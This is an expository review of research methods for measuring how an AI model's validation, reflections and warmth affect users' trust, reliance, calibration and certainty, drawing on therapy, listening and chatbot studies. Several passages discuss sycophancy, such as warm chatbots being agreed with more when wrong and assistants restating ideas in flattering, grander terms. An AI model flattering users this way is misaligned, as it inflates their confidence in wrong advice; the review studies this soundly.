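How strongly an assistant uses a move may matter as much as whether it uses it at all. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared five levels of validation and found that trust in the assistant and its perceived competence rose at moderate levels but fell when validation became excessive. An experiment that compares only no validation with heavy validation could therefore find no effect, or a negative one, and miss a rise at moderate levels.

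Some of the test replies should give wrong advice, because if the advice is always right, every increase in acceptance looks like an improvement. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots to look up information, found that participants agreed more with a warm chatbot when its answer was incorrect.

To study the user's own view, the researcher also needs some cases in which that view is mistaken. Participants can, for example, read a few messages and then play the person in the office. Only the researcher has the full record, which shows in half of the cases that Dana's figures were late, and in the other half that they arrived on time and went to spam. However, participants care less about an invented quarrel than about their own.

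### What to record

Participants should commit to an answer, and say how confident they are in it, before they see the assistant's reply. Otherwise, a user who had already planned to do what the assistant suggests would look like one who followed its advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes, in its account of reliance, that the researcher knows what the person would have predicted without the advice.

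After the reply, participants rate each of the three beliefs as a percentage. They then make a choice, which should have consequences. Jacovi and Miller argue that trust requires risk, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures nothing of interest. *Rel-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) used a simple version of such a choice. People saw a trivia question and the opening of an assistant's answer, such as "I'm certain it's...", and either relied on the answer or said they would look it up later. Relying on the answer gained points if it was right and lost points if it was wrong, while looking it up scored zero. The points didn't affect people's pay, so the risk was mild.

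Researchers need to measure checking separately from trust, because it doesn't simply decline as trust rises. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users and found practically no correlation (r = .01) between how much they said they trusted a chatbot's answers and how much they said they double-checked them before acting. The survey measured each with a single question, and people may overstate how much they check. Still, a reflection could make people check less without changing their trust ratings, or change their trust ratings without affecting how much they check.

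Conversation logs capture only some of the checking that users do. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) had a language model label what users did next in 489,283 real exchanges. When users replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, they questioned or disputed it 28.7% of the time. Biswas and Lin counted all other such replies as acceptance, even if the user had confirmed the answer through a web search. In an experiment, researchers can give participants a search box and record whether they open it and how long they use it.

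The time users take to respond is worth recording even when they don't search for more information. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), health workers went along with one friendly chatbot without much reflection on questions they already knew the answers to. A chatbot styled like the health department had the opposite effect, and one worker described slowing down to compare its answer with their own.

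Later behavior is the last measure and the hardest to collect. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring the outcomes of advice days or weeks later when the consequences take that long to appear. For the user at work, the researcher would want to know a week later whether the user sent the email, what happened with Dana, and how sure the user now is about who was at fault.

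### Calibration and weight of advice

With confidence ratings and an answer key, the researcher can ask how well confidence matches accuracy. The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts judgments into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. In the notation that Steyvers and colleagues use, with *N* judgments in *M* bins,

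$$ECE=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,conf(B_m)-acc(B_m)\,\bigr|.$$

Suppose users give 100 answers a confidence of 70% and 60 of them are right, and give another 100 a confidence of 90% and 80 are right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 10 points in both groups, so the calibration error is 0.10. It would also be 0.10 if users were 10 points underconfident in both groups, because the formula uses only the size of each gap. A researcher who suspects that reflections make people overconfident should therefore also report average confidence minus accuracy, with its sign.

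A user can be well calibrated without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. If an assistant is right 80% of the time, a user who says "80%" every time has no calibration error at all. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained information about likely errors that the models' wording did not convey to readers.

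Where the advice is a number, the researcher can measure how far people move toward it. Weight of advice is

$$WOA=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}.$$

If a user puts the chance that an email will clear things up at 70%, the assistant puts it at 30%, and the user then settles on 50%, the weight of advice is (50 − 70) / (30 − 70) = 0.5. The weight is 0 if the user ignores the advice and 1 if the user adopts it. It is undefined when the advice matches the user's first estimate. A higher weight is not necessarily worse, since a user who knows less than the assistant should move a long way toward its estimate. But a reflection that raises the weight people give to good and bad advice alike points to a problem.

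### Appropriate reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure good and bad reliance separately. Participants decide, get advice, and decide again. The researcher then calculates two proportions:

$$\text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{\text{wrong at first, got right advice, followed it}}{\text{wrong at first, got right advice}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance}=\frac{\text{right at first, got wrong advice, ignored it}}{\text{right at first, got wrong advice}}$$

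Both measures should be as close to 1 as possible. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if a person with the AI's advice does better than either the person or the AI alone. Someone who accepts all the advice can't meet that standard, because they can only match the AI.

An intervention can improve one proportion and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that showed only which features mattered, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The intervals were wide (0.3% to 32.9% for the gain), but a single score for "use of the AI" would have hidden the loss.

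Researchers haven't agreed on one standard. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found three conceptions of appropriate reliance. Ten studies used one, ten used another, and two used the third. Results are therefore hard to compare even when the studies all use the phrase "appropriate reliance".

Schemmer and colleagues' measure has a more specific gap when applied to validation. It excludes cases in which the AI's advice matches the person's first decision, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. That makes sense for advice, but it also excludes cases in which an assistant agrees with a user who is wrong about Dana. The user may become much more certain without changing any decision, and only confidence ratings from before and after would show it.

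### Signal detection

A reflection might make people better at judging an assistant's answers, or it might only make them accept more of them. Signal detection theory separates these two effects. In its model, answers vary in how convincing they seem to the user. Right answers seem more convincing on average, but some wrong answers seem more convincing than some right ones. The user accepts every answer that seems more convincing than some cutoff.

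Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong answers make, in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, shows where the user puts the cutoff. If *H* is the share of right answers that the user accepts and *F* is the share of wrong answers that the user accepts, then

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H)+z(F)\,],$$

where *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A negative criterion means that the user leans toward accepting.

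Suppose that without reflections, people accept 70% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. With reflections, they accept 80% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reflections | 70% | 50% | 0.52 | −0.26 |
| With reflections | 80% | 65% | 0.46 | −0.61 |

With reflections, people accept both right and wrong answers more often and are no better at telling them apart. Nearly all of the change is in the criterion, the threshold for accepting an answer. A company that tested only right answers would see acceptance rise by ten points and might mistakenly conclude that reflections help people use good advice.

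Whether this does harm depends on how often the assistant is right. If it is right 80% of the time, people make the correct choice (accepting a right answer or refusing a wrong one) in 66% of cases without reflections and 71% with them. Accepting every answer would do better still, at 80%. If the assistant is right only half the time, reflections reduce correct choices from 60% to 57.5%. Reflections make no difference overall when the assistant is right 60% of the time. These figures treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer is four times as bad as refusing a right one, reflections do harm unless the assistant is right at least 86% of the time. As with the wary user in the earlier table, accepting more answers can be useful even when nothing the user has learned supports it.

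*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a result of this kind, but for written explanations instead of reflections. Adding explanations raised its measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet the effect of explanations on how often participants followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. In one of the comparisons, participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

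A few details can trip up anyone who compares d′ across studies:

- *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts only cases in which the person's first decision differed from the AI's. This keeps people who already agreed from looking like people who gave in.
- *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) counts errors caught as hits, so accepting a wrong answer is a miss. That leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of the criterion.
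- Rates of 0% or 100% make the formula infinite. The same paper adds half a count to the hits and one to the total, so a person who accepts four right answers out of four gets (4 + 0.5) / (4 + 1) = 90%.

### How many people it takes

Suppose that half of the people who read filler accept the advice, and a researcher wants to be able to detect a rise to 60% among people who read a reflection. With the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting the effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm), the number needed in each arm is

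$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.5\times0.5+0.6\times0.4)}{(0.6-0.5)^2}\approx 385.$$

Detecting a five-point effect instead of a ten-point one would take about 1,560 people per arm. Even for a ten-point effect, comparing all nine groups pair by pair would take 3,465 people, at 385 per group. Randomizing the moves separately takes fewer people, because everyone who saw validation can be compared with everyone who didn't, whatever else was in their reply. About 770 people would then be enough to test each move for a ten-point effect, as long as the moves don't change each other's effects.

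Showing that discrimination has changed is far harder than showing that acceptance has risen. In the worked case, reflections raised acceptance by 10 points for right answers and 15 for wrong ones. A researcher would need about 2,660 judgments for each of the four acceptance rates to detect that five-point difference reliably. Most experiments of this kind will be large enough to show that acceptance rose but too small to show whether d′ fell slightly or stayed the same.

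Researchers can get more data from each person by having them judge many answers. Schemmer and colleagues gave 16 hotel reviews to each of 200 people, and Zhou and colleagues had groups of 50 people make 60 or 90 decisions each. But one person's judgments resemble each other, so researchers learn less from 16 judgments by one person than from one judgment by each of 16 people.

### Common pitfalls

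Participants who guess what a study is about may give the answers they think the researcher wants. Someone who rates their confidence, reads a sympathetic sentence, and then rates it again can probably guess the study's purpose. The risk is greater if each person sees both warm and plain replies, as in the greeting experiment by Zhou and colleagues, who chose that design because people differ so much in how readily they rely on anything. A researcher can limit the problem by showing each person only one style and letting half of the participants skip the first rating, to see whether that rating changes the result. Asking participants at the end what they thought the study was about also helps.

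Trust questionnaires may partly measure how much people like the assistant. In the greeting experiment, openings such as "I'm happy to help!" raised ratings of the assistant's warmth by 33% and of its competence by 8%, but reliance rose by only 1.7%. A questionnaire that mixed warmth with competence would have made the greeting seem far more consequential than it was. A study of reflections needs a scale that scores emotional and cognitive trust separately, such as the one in *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024). Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the most widely used questionnaire on 1,485 people and found that it measures trust and distrust as two separate things, although its designers intended it to measure one. Adding them into a single score could hide the effect of a reflection that reduces distrust without increasing trust.

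Even a good questionnaire is a poor substitute for observing what people do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of .425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations, so self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behavior.

An experiment with only one exchange can also mislead. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that trust started high and fell over repeated conversations, contrary to its hypothesis that people would start out wary and gain trust as the assistant proved accurate. When participants got no feedback on accuracy, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them as much as one that was always right. A one-turn experiment therefore measures people when their trust is highest, which may leave reflections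 little room to raise it. It also misses effects that build over several turns, such as when each summary restates the previous one in grander terms. In longer conversations, though, participants write different follow-up messages, so the assistant's replies are no longer identical across participants. A reasonable compromise is to keep the first few replies fixed, let the conversation run freely afterward, and analyze the free part separately.

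The evidence so far is against replacing human participants with language models that play users, even though recruiting several thousand people is expensive. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, had several open models choose between relying on an assistant and looking up the answer. The model that came closest to people's reliance rates still missed them by 22.5 percentage points on average. When the assistant sounded unsure about a philosophy question, people relied on it 6.2% of the time, while one small model relied on it 73.4% of the time. Newer models might do better, but checking this would require running the experiment with people.

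Simulated users also behave differently from people in conversation. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), they used polite expressions such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for people. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people talk with four models and had GPT-4o play each person. The simulation roughly reproduced the overall ranking of the models but was much worse at predicting individual judgments, and its conversations developed differently. Simulated users can still help find badly written replies before the real experiment, but they are a poor way to measure how much a single kind sentence changes a person's confidence.

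## What reflections do to the speaker when the listener is human

Most of the evidence on whether reflections make people feel heard, and whether feeling heard makes them more certain, comes from studies of human listeners (therapists, interviewers, and research assistants trained to listen well or less well). There are many such studies, but few vary only the reflections. Therapy researchers mostly count reflections and look for correlations, and experimenters usually change several things about the listener at once.

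### Empathy and reflection in therapy

Clients of more empathic therapists tend to do better. In *Therapist empathy and client outcome*, Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2018) pooled 82 samples with 6,138 clients and found a correlation of .28 between a therapist's empathy and the client's outcome, which corresponds to about 8% of the variation in outcomes.

Therapists show empathy partly by reflecting, but a correlation between empathy and improvement wouldn't establish that reflections work. Clients who are already improving may rate their therapist as more empathic because they are improving, and some clients may be both easier to understand and easier to help. Therapists who reflect also do other things. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, which covered 1,573 sessions, found that reflection, interpretation and reaction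 to the client were correlated closely enough to form a single "general empathy" score. If clients benefit from that mixture, a correlation can't show which part helped them.

In the 2018 analysis, ratings of how empathic the therapist seemed, whether from clients, observers or the therapists themselves, predicted outcome better than tests of how accurately the therapist understood the client. This doesn't prove that accuracy is unimportant, because accuracy is hard to test and poor tests would predict poorly. But it suggests that clients can benefit from a therapist who seems to understand them, somewhat independently of how well the therapist actually does.

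Two of these researchers later studied reflections themselves. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) combined 43 samples, totaling 2,710 clients. It tested whether therapists who reflected, or reflected more often, got better results, regardless of how well they reflected. The table compares its correlations with the one for empathy.

| What researchers compared | Samples | Average correlation |
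|---|---|---|
| Therapist's empathy and outcome after therapy | 82 | .28 |
| Reflections and what the client said next | 17 | −.01 |
| Reflections and the client's rating of that moment | 7 | .04 |
| Reflections and how much of the session's client talk was productive | 5 | .14 |
| Reflections and ratings after the session | 3 | .01 |
| Reflections and outcome after therapy | 22 | .03 |

None of the correlations for reflections differs reliably from zero. In an older review of 14 studies, eight found no association between reflections and outcome, five found a negative one, and one found a positive one.

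This doesn't show that reflections do nothing. Therapists may reflect more when a client is struggling, which could hide a real benefit. Elliott and colleagues also entered a correlation of zero whenever a study reported only that its result was not significant, which pulls the average toward zero. However, they also found signs of publication bias, which would push it the other way.

The larger problem is that the count combines good and bad reflections. Elliott and colleagues describe two moments in therapy with a client they call Paula. In one, Paula says she has begun to stand up for herself and worries about going too far. The therapist sums this up as finding a healthy balance, and Paula nods and confirms it. In an earlier session, the therapist makes an ambitious guess about why Paula feels like a failure. Paula is silent, sighs, waits almost nine seconds more, and says "no". A coder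 would count each response as one reflection. Elliott and colleagues think a therapist with the right training would have recognized the sigh as disagreement. A user who reads a chatbot's wrong guess may sigh too, but the chatbot can't detect the disagreement unless the user types an objection.

Therapists can also believe they are conveying more understanding when the client notices no difference. In *Interpersonal Synchrony During a Client–Therapist Role-Play Interaction*, people playing therapists focused either on the client's emotions or on solutions. The therapists rated their own empathy higher when they focused on emotions (58.4 against 56.3 on one scale), but the clients' ratings were almost identical (58.4 and 58.2). This is evidence that the second step of the argument does not always hold, since focusing on emotions did not make clients feel noticeably better understood.

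### Steering by choosing what to reflect

Rogers worried about counselors' persuasive powers, but in 1966 the psychologist Charles Truax argued that Rogers had unintentionally used his own. Truax analyzed excerpts from recordings of one long, successful therapy that Rogers conducted. Rogers responded with more empathy and warmth to some kinds of statement, such as those that showed insight, than to others, and most of the kinds he favored became more common during the therapy. If Truax was right, Rogers changed what his client talked about without asserting anything. But Truax studied only one client, who was getting better. Clients who improve probably show more insight whoever is listening, and most therapists would respond warmly to it.

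Motivational interviewing uses this kind of selection on purpose. In *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*, Miller and Rose (2009) name two active components, an empathic relationship and the selective drawing out and reinforcing of change talk. The theory therefore predicts that skilled interviewing will produce more change talk, and that clients who produce more of it will change more. Researchers can check both predictions in recordings.

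Magill and colleagues tested both predictions in *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process*. According to the summary in *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV*, counselors who used more of the method's skills heard much more change talk, but also more sustain talk (reasons to carry on as before), which the theory did not predict. The skills had only a small association with the share of talk that favored change. It seems that skilled interviewers mostly get people to say more about both sides, and only slightly increase the share that favors change.

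The amount of change talk (what clients said in favor of changing) did not predict whether they changed their behavior, but its share of what they said about changing did. More sustain talk (what they said against changing) went with worse outcomes. *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials*, which includes a trial of counseling for harmful drinking in Goa, India, similarly concludes that reducing sustain talk matters more than encouraging change talk. So what a counselor does not reflect may matter as much as what they do reflect. But clients who voice few objections may have had few to begin with, which would have made them more likely to change anyway.

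These skills include affirmations and questions as well as reflections. The closest study of reflections in particular is *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence*, a statement-by-statement analysis of 66 sessions with patients who had schizophrenia. When therapists reflected a reason or intention to take the medication, patients usually continued with change talk. Sustain talk mainly followed reflections about not taking it. After affirmations, or reminders that the decision was the patient's own, patients said something neutral nine times out of ten.

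Some of this pattern would appear even if reflections had no effect. A patient who complains about side effects will tend to get reflections about them, and will quite likely keep complaining about them. A better test would take statements that contain both sides, such as "the pills help, but they make me fat", and have therapists reflect one randomly chosen side of each. The pooled evidence points to a modest effect at most. In the 2023 analysis by Elliott and colleagues, reflections of change talk had an average correlation of .12 with good results (interval −.08 to .31).

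A listener can also push someone away from a view by overstating it. *Attitudes in an interpersonal context* (Itzchakov and DeMarree, 2022) describes a technique called paradoxical thinking, in which people hear an exaggerated version of their own position and begin to find it irrational. The technique seems to work best on people who already hold extreme views, partly because they feel that the exaggeration threatens their identity, but the exaggeration can't be too extreme. A chatbot that restates a business idea in grander terms also exaggerates, but in a way that flatters the user, so there is little reason to expect the user to back away from the idea.

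### Experiments on paraphrase and mimicry

In 2010, Harry Weger and colleagues tested paraphrasing by itself. Trained interviewers talked with 180 students and either paraphrased what the students said or gave simple acknowledgments such as "OK". The students liked the paraphrasing interviewers more, but they did not feel more understood or more satisfied with the conversation. In 2014, Weger's team compared active listening with advice and with simple acknowledgments. This time, the people who received active listening felt more understood than those in either of the other groups. They also liked the listener more than people who received simple acknowledgments did, but they were no more satisfied than people who received advice. Neither experiment tested whether speakers would believe what the listener told them.

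Seehausen, Kazzer and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of Empathic Paraphrasing*, interviewed 20 people about a situation much like the quarrel with Dana, a current or recent conflict with a partner, friend, roommate, neighbor or relative. The interviewer, who had 190 hours of training in conflict resolution, asked ten open questions, such as what exactly bothered them about the other person's behavior. After every other answer, she summarized the facts, said how she thought the person felt and why, and asked whether she had understood correctly. After the rest, she silently took notes. Half of the participants got a paraphrase after their first answer.

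People felt less bad after a paraphrase than after note-taking, with average moods of −0.55 and −0.93 on a scale from −4 to 4. They also spoke more quietly when they answered the next question. But their heart rate was higher during paraphrasing, averaging about 90 beats per minute against 83 during note-taking, and their skin's electrical response was stronger. Seehausen and colleagues had expected paraphrases to calm the body. They suggest that when people hear their feelings put into words, they attend to them more closely, which is briefly arousing and may help to resolve them.

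Another explanation is that people will be more alert when someone talks to them about their private quarrel than when they watch someone write. Seehausen and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the silent comparison, which they chose because any spoken comment on an emotional story would have had its own effects. That is true, but the choice means the experiment can't separate the effect of being paraphrased from the effect of being spoken to. The "paraphrases" were also largely complex reflections, since they included the interviewer's view of what the person felt and why.

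Seehausen and colleagues showed that people can feel better when a listener reflects back their side of a quarrel. They didn't measure whether the speakers became surer that the other person was to blame. They hoped that paraphrasing might make people more willing to consider the other party's perspective, and suggested testing this. It could also make people less willing, because someone who already feels better has less reason to ask for the other side.

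Mirroring has a longer experimental record. Seehausen and colleagues list many studies, up to 2012, in which people who were subtly imitated liked the imitator more and behaved more helpfully, even toward people who weren't involved. In one study, negotiators who mimicked their counterparts got better deals, apparently because the counterparts trusted them more. That trust would be clearly unwarranted, since copying someone's posture isn't evidence of honesty.

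Later evidence is less favorable. In 2016, Joanna Hale and Antonia Hamilton had people talk with virtual characters, some of which copied their head and upper-body movements. In the first experiment, people felt more rapport with the characters that copied them. In the second, which the researchers had registered in advance, mimicry had no detectable effect on rapport or trust. The samples were small (50 and 40 people), and most of this work concerns movement rather than words. An assistant may not gain much trust merely by copying a user's expressions, such as "lol".

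### Clarity, ambivalence and extremity

Social psychologists including Guy Itzchakov, Avraham Kluger and Kenneth DeMarree have studied how explaining an opinion to a good listener affects that opinion. They define high-quality listening as paying attention, understanding what the speaker means, and showing a nonjudgmental, well-meaning attitude. It includes reflections, eye contact, nodding and good questions, but does not require the listener to agree.

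Itzchakov, DeMarree and colleagues rely on a distinction between being clear about what your attitude is and being convinced that it is correct. The user in the example might come to see clearly that the public setting is what hurts, without becoming any surer that Dana was at fault. In *The Listener Sets the Tone* (2018), they reported five experiments in which high-quality listening made speakers clearer about their attitudes but not more convinced that those attitudes were correct. Speakers also became more willing to express their views, though not more intent on persuading others.

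This is the most direct evidence from human listeners on whether feeling heard makes people surer of their own views, and it suggests that it doesn't. But the evidence applies to listeners who withhold judgment. A listener who says "anyone would feel betrayed" has taken a position on what happened, which the listeners in these experiments were not supposed to do.

Good listening also seems to make people see more sides of an issue. Itzchakov and DeMarree report that speakers who felt well listened to were more aware that their view had both positive and negative aspects, and held less extreme attitudes. People who see both sides usually feel torn, but these speakers felt less torn than expected, apparently because the listener's acceptance made the inconsistency easier to tolerate. That probably helps someone who has been avoiding the subject. But feeling torn is one reason people look for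 more information before they act, and a speaker who no longer feels torn might stop looking too soon.

The most demanding tests involve disagreement. In *Listening to Understand*, Itzchakov, Weinstein and colleagues (2024) had students in Israel read an article on a current controversy, write a short essay giving their view, and discuss it over video for ten minutes with a research assistant. The research assistant said they held the opposite view but offered no counterarguments. In one condition, the research assistant kept eye contact, showed interest, and summarized the student's position at least once, with words such as "I want to make sure I understand". In the other, the research assistant gave minimal, neutral feedback and appeared distracted at least once.

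One experiment with 195 students concerned COVID-19 vaccination cards. The researchers measured how extreme the students' views were by their distance from the midpoint of a nine-point scale, from 0 to 4. Extremity fell by 0.37 among students who had a good listener and did not change reliably among the others. On average, the students with a good listener moved slightly toward the middle from whichever side they had started on, without switching sides. The listeners weren't trying to change anyone's mind, unlike canvassers who listen to voters to win them over.

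Speakers might assume that a listener who paraphrases without objecting agrees with them, and the experiments partly test this. In an earlier experiment with 170 students, those with a good listener rated the listener's attitude as more similar to their own (2.46 against 1.73 on a five-point scale), even though the listener had told them the opposite. In the vaccination experiment, students with a good listener were not significantly more likely to think they had changed the listener's mind. Those who felt more similar to the listener tended to think they had changed their own minds more. The students therefore did not seem to mistake understanding for agreement, but they had been told plainly that the listener disagreed, whereas an assistant that only paraphrases does not state any disagreement.

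There are reasons for caution about the size of these effects:

- **Trained listeners.** The assistants had about 15 hours of listening training, and each played both roles, so they knew which result the researchers hoped for.
- **A weak comparison.** A listener who is visibly distracted may do some harm, which would make the good listener look more effective than they were.
- **A bundle of behaviors.** Nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the summaries and how much from eye contact and facial expression, which a text-based assistant doesn't have.

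Listening has less effect on speakers when the listeners are ordinary people. In *The effects of listening on speaker and listener*, Moin, Weinstein and colleagues (2024) used a video to train one member of each pair to listen, then let the pair talk naturally about the speaker's character strengths. Good listening increased the pair's shared positive feeling. It did not make speakers feel more authentic, less anxious, or more inclined to use their strengths afterward, although earlier studies had found lower anxiety.

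### Whether clearer also means more accurate

Itzchakov and DeMarree illustrate good listening with a story. Carla is thinking of quitting because her manager puts too much pressure on her. She tells her friend Cheryl, who listens attentively and asks questions that show understanding. Carla recalls coping with even more pressure when she enjoyed her work, and concludes that the real problem is her lost motivation, not her manager. The story presents this as a discovery, and it may be one. But the manager may have caused her to lose motivation, and nothing in the conversation could show whether that happened. Carla's view of her problem is clearer afterward, but it may not be more accurate.

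The experiments also don't show whether listening makes people's beliefs more accurate. They ask people what they think and how they feel about it, but there is no established correct answer to whether Israel should issue vaccination cards. A less extreme attitude isn't necessarily more accurate. If Dana did send her figures two days late and then lied about it, a user who moves from "it was Dana's fault" to "we were probably both at fault" has moved away from the truth. In the vaccination experiment, Itzchakov and colleagues measured students' certainty only before the conversation, to see whether it made them harder to influence. It made no detectable difference to the effect of listening. They would have needed to measure certainty again afterward to find out whether good listening increased it.

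Moderation may also depend on what speakers already know. Itzchakov and DeMarree cite research in which people rehearsed what they knew about a topic before discussing it. Their attitudes became more moderate, more extreme, or stayed the same, depending on whether the material they rehearsed was favorable or unfavorable. The students in the vaccination experiment had read an article about the complexities of the issue, so a good listener could help them recall points on both sides. A user who has just left a humiliating meeting has mostly one side to recall. Reflection might then lead the user to rehearse the grievance and take a more extreme view, but these experiments did not test such a case.

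In political conversations, people's sense of openness can rise without a matching change in opinion. *Harmony in Political Discourse?* (Itzchakov, Navon and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with Americans, none of which involved a live conversation. In the first, people recalled talking with a supporter of the opposing party who had listened well, badly, or in an unspecified way. In the second, they imagined such a conversation from a written description. In the third, they watched a video of a good or average listener, then imagined talking politics with someone who behaved like that. The paper gives the first experiment's sample as 379 people in one place and 450 in another, and the group sizes add up to 456.

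Across the three experiments, good listening made people feel considerably more open (d = 0.74, where d is the difference in standard deviations). Their views of the opposing party did not change (d = 0.03). They were slightly more willing to interact with its supporters (d = 0.20), but that difference was close to zero in the third experiment, the largest and the only one registered in advance. The researchers measured openness by asking people how well words such as "curious", "creative" and "intellectual" described how they felt. These are pleasant feelings, and a good listener may well make people feel more intellectual without making them readier to revise an opinion.

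Participants in the third experiment also rated how much insight they gained, meaning whether the conversation made them think more deeply or discover something new about themselves. The same measure was used in the live disagreements. People who had imagined a good listener scored 5.24 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.62 for those who had imagined an average one. The more likely explanation is that people expect to gain insight when someone listens well and answer accordingly, though they may have worked something out while writing about the imagined conversation. In the vaccination experiment, students with a good listener also reported more insight, but the same expectation could have raised their ratings, so the ratings are weak evidence that they understood the issue any better.

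## Feeling heard by a chatbot in mental-health and coaching trials

The second step of the argument, that reflecting and validating make people feel heard, mostly holds for chatbots, even though they can't nod, keep eye contact or hear a sigh, and users generally know that no person is listening. The trials provide much less evidence about what people believe afterward. They assessed symptoms, motivation or closeness, and the best-known ones never measured whether users' trust matched how often the chatbot was right.

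### Feeling heard and the AI label

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, tested separately the effects of who wrote a message and who the recipient thought wrote it. Messages from AI made recipients feel more heard than messages from people, but recipients felt less heard when they learned that a message came from AI, according to USC, the researchers' university. The two effects roughly canceled out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that people felt equally heard by AI and by humans when the labels were accurate. That comparison is the closest to ordinary use, because people who open an assistant know they are talking to an AI.

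In a follow-up study, outside raters judged the same kind of replies. Yin and colleagues concluded that AI was better than people at offering emotional support without adding too many practical suggestions, since such suggestions may get in the way of feeling heard. An assistant asked whether to email the whole team has to give practical advice, so people may feel less heard in an ordinary advice conversation than they did in this experiment.

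Some of the benefit may not depend on the listener. *Third-party evaluators* describes another experiment in which people benefited from talking about their emotions for 25 minutes, whether they believed they were talking to an AI or a person.

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people rated medical advice labelled "human", "AI" or "human + AI". The AI label lowered ratings of empathy by 0.27 standard deviations and of reliability by 0.28, but did not change how easy people found the advice to understand. So people start out slightly more sceptical of both the empathy and the reliability of advice from a machine, and reflective listening could be wearing down that caution, which is sometimes justified. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* states its finding in its title, which suggests that people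 want something from a human listener that ratings don't capture.

A chatbot's tone affects how close people feel to it, even when they know it is a machine. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, describes two experiments by Alessia Telari and colleagues in Italy. In the first, 163 people chatted for eight minutes with a chatbot that had instructions to be warm and empathetic, instructions to be factual, or no special instructions. The warm version got higher ratings for empathy and closeness, while the version with no special instructions scored about the same as the factual one. In the second experiment, with 158 people, tone mattered more than whether the chatbot asked small-talk or personal questions. Feeling understood and cared for was the main link between what people disclosed and how close they felt.

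Feeling close to a chatbot is different from trusting what it says. Tran, Cha and Jeong (2025), in *A Robot That Listens*, measured both feeling listened to and trust, using a talking robot instead of a text chatbot. The robot asked each person nine questions, including one about their most terrible memory. For a third of the participants, it only asked the questions. For another third, it also made brief responses such as "oh no..." while they spoke. For the rest, it made these brief responses and then used GPT-4o to paraphrase the answer, reflect feelings and show validation.

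| Measure | Questions only | Brief responses | Brief responses and active listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seemed to pay attention (mean, 4-point scale) | 2.45 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Trust (median, 5-point scale) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Closeness (median, 7-point scale) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

People felt much more listened to when the robot paraphrased and validated what they said. Their median trust in it was lower, but that difference could easily be due to chance. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only very large differences, of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. It shows that people can feel listened to without a dramatic rise in trust, but it could have missed a moderate rise.

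### What users say they want

People ask for reflective listening when researchers offer it as a feature. In *Patient-Centered Communication Preferences in AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots*, Angermayr, Neuendorf and Scherr (2026) asked 414 Americans which features were most and least important to them when seeking mental health advice, showing them four at a time. Of the eight features related to interaction and support, "attentiveness and listening skills" ranked first and "empathy and emotional support" ranked sixth. Users may therefore care more about whether a listener has taken in what they said than about whether it responds to how they feel.

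In the second study, 268 people repeatedly chose between two imaginary mental-health chatbots that differed in six features. Reflective listening had the largest effect on their choices, with a coefficient of 1.26, which multiplies the odds of choosing a chatbot by about 3.5. The ability to assess several symptoms had almost the same effect (1.25), and giving a detailed explanation instead of a brief overview had a smaller one (0.83).

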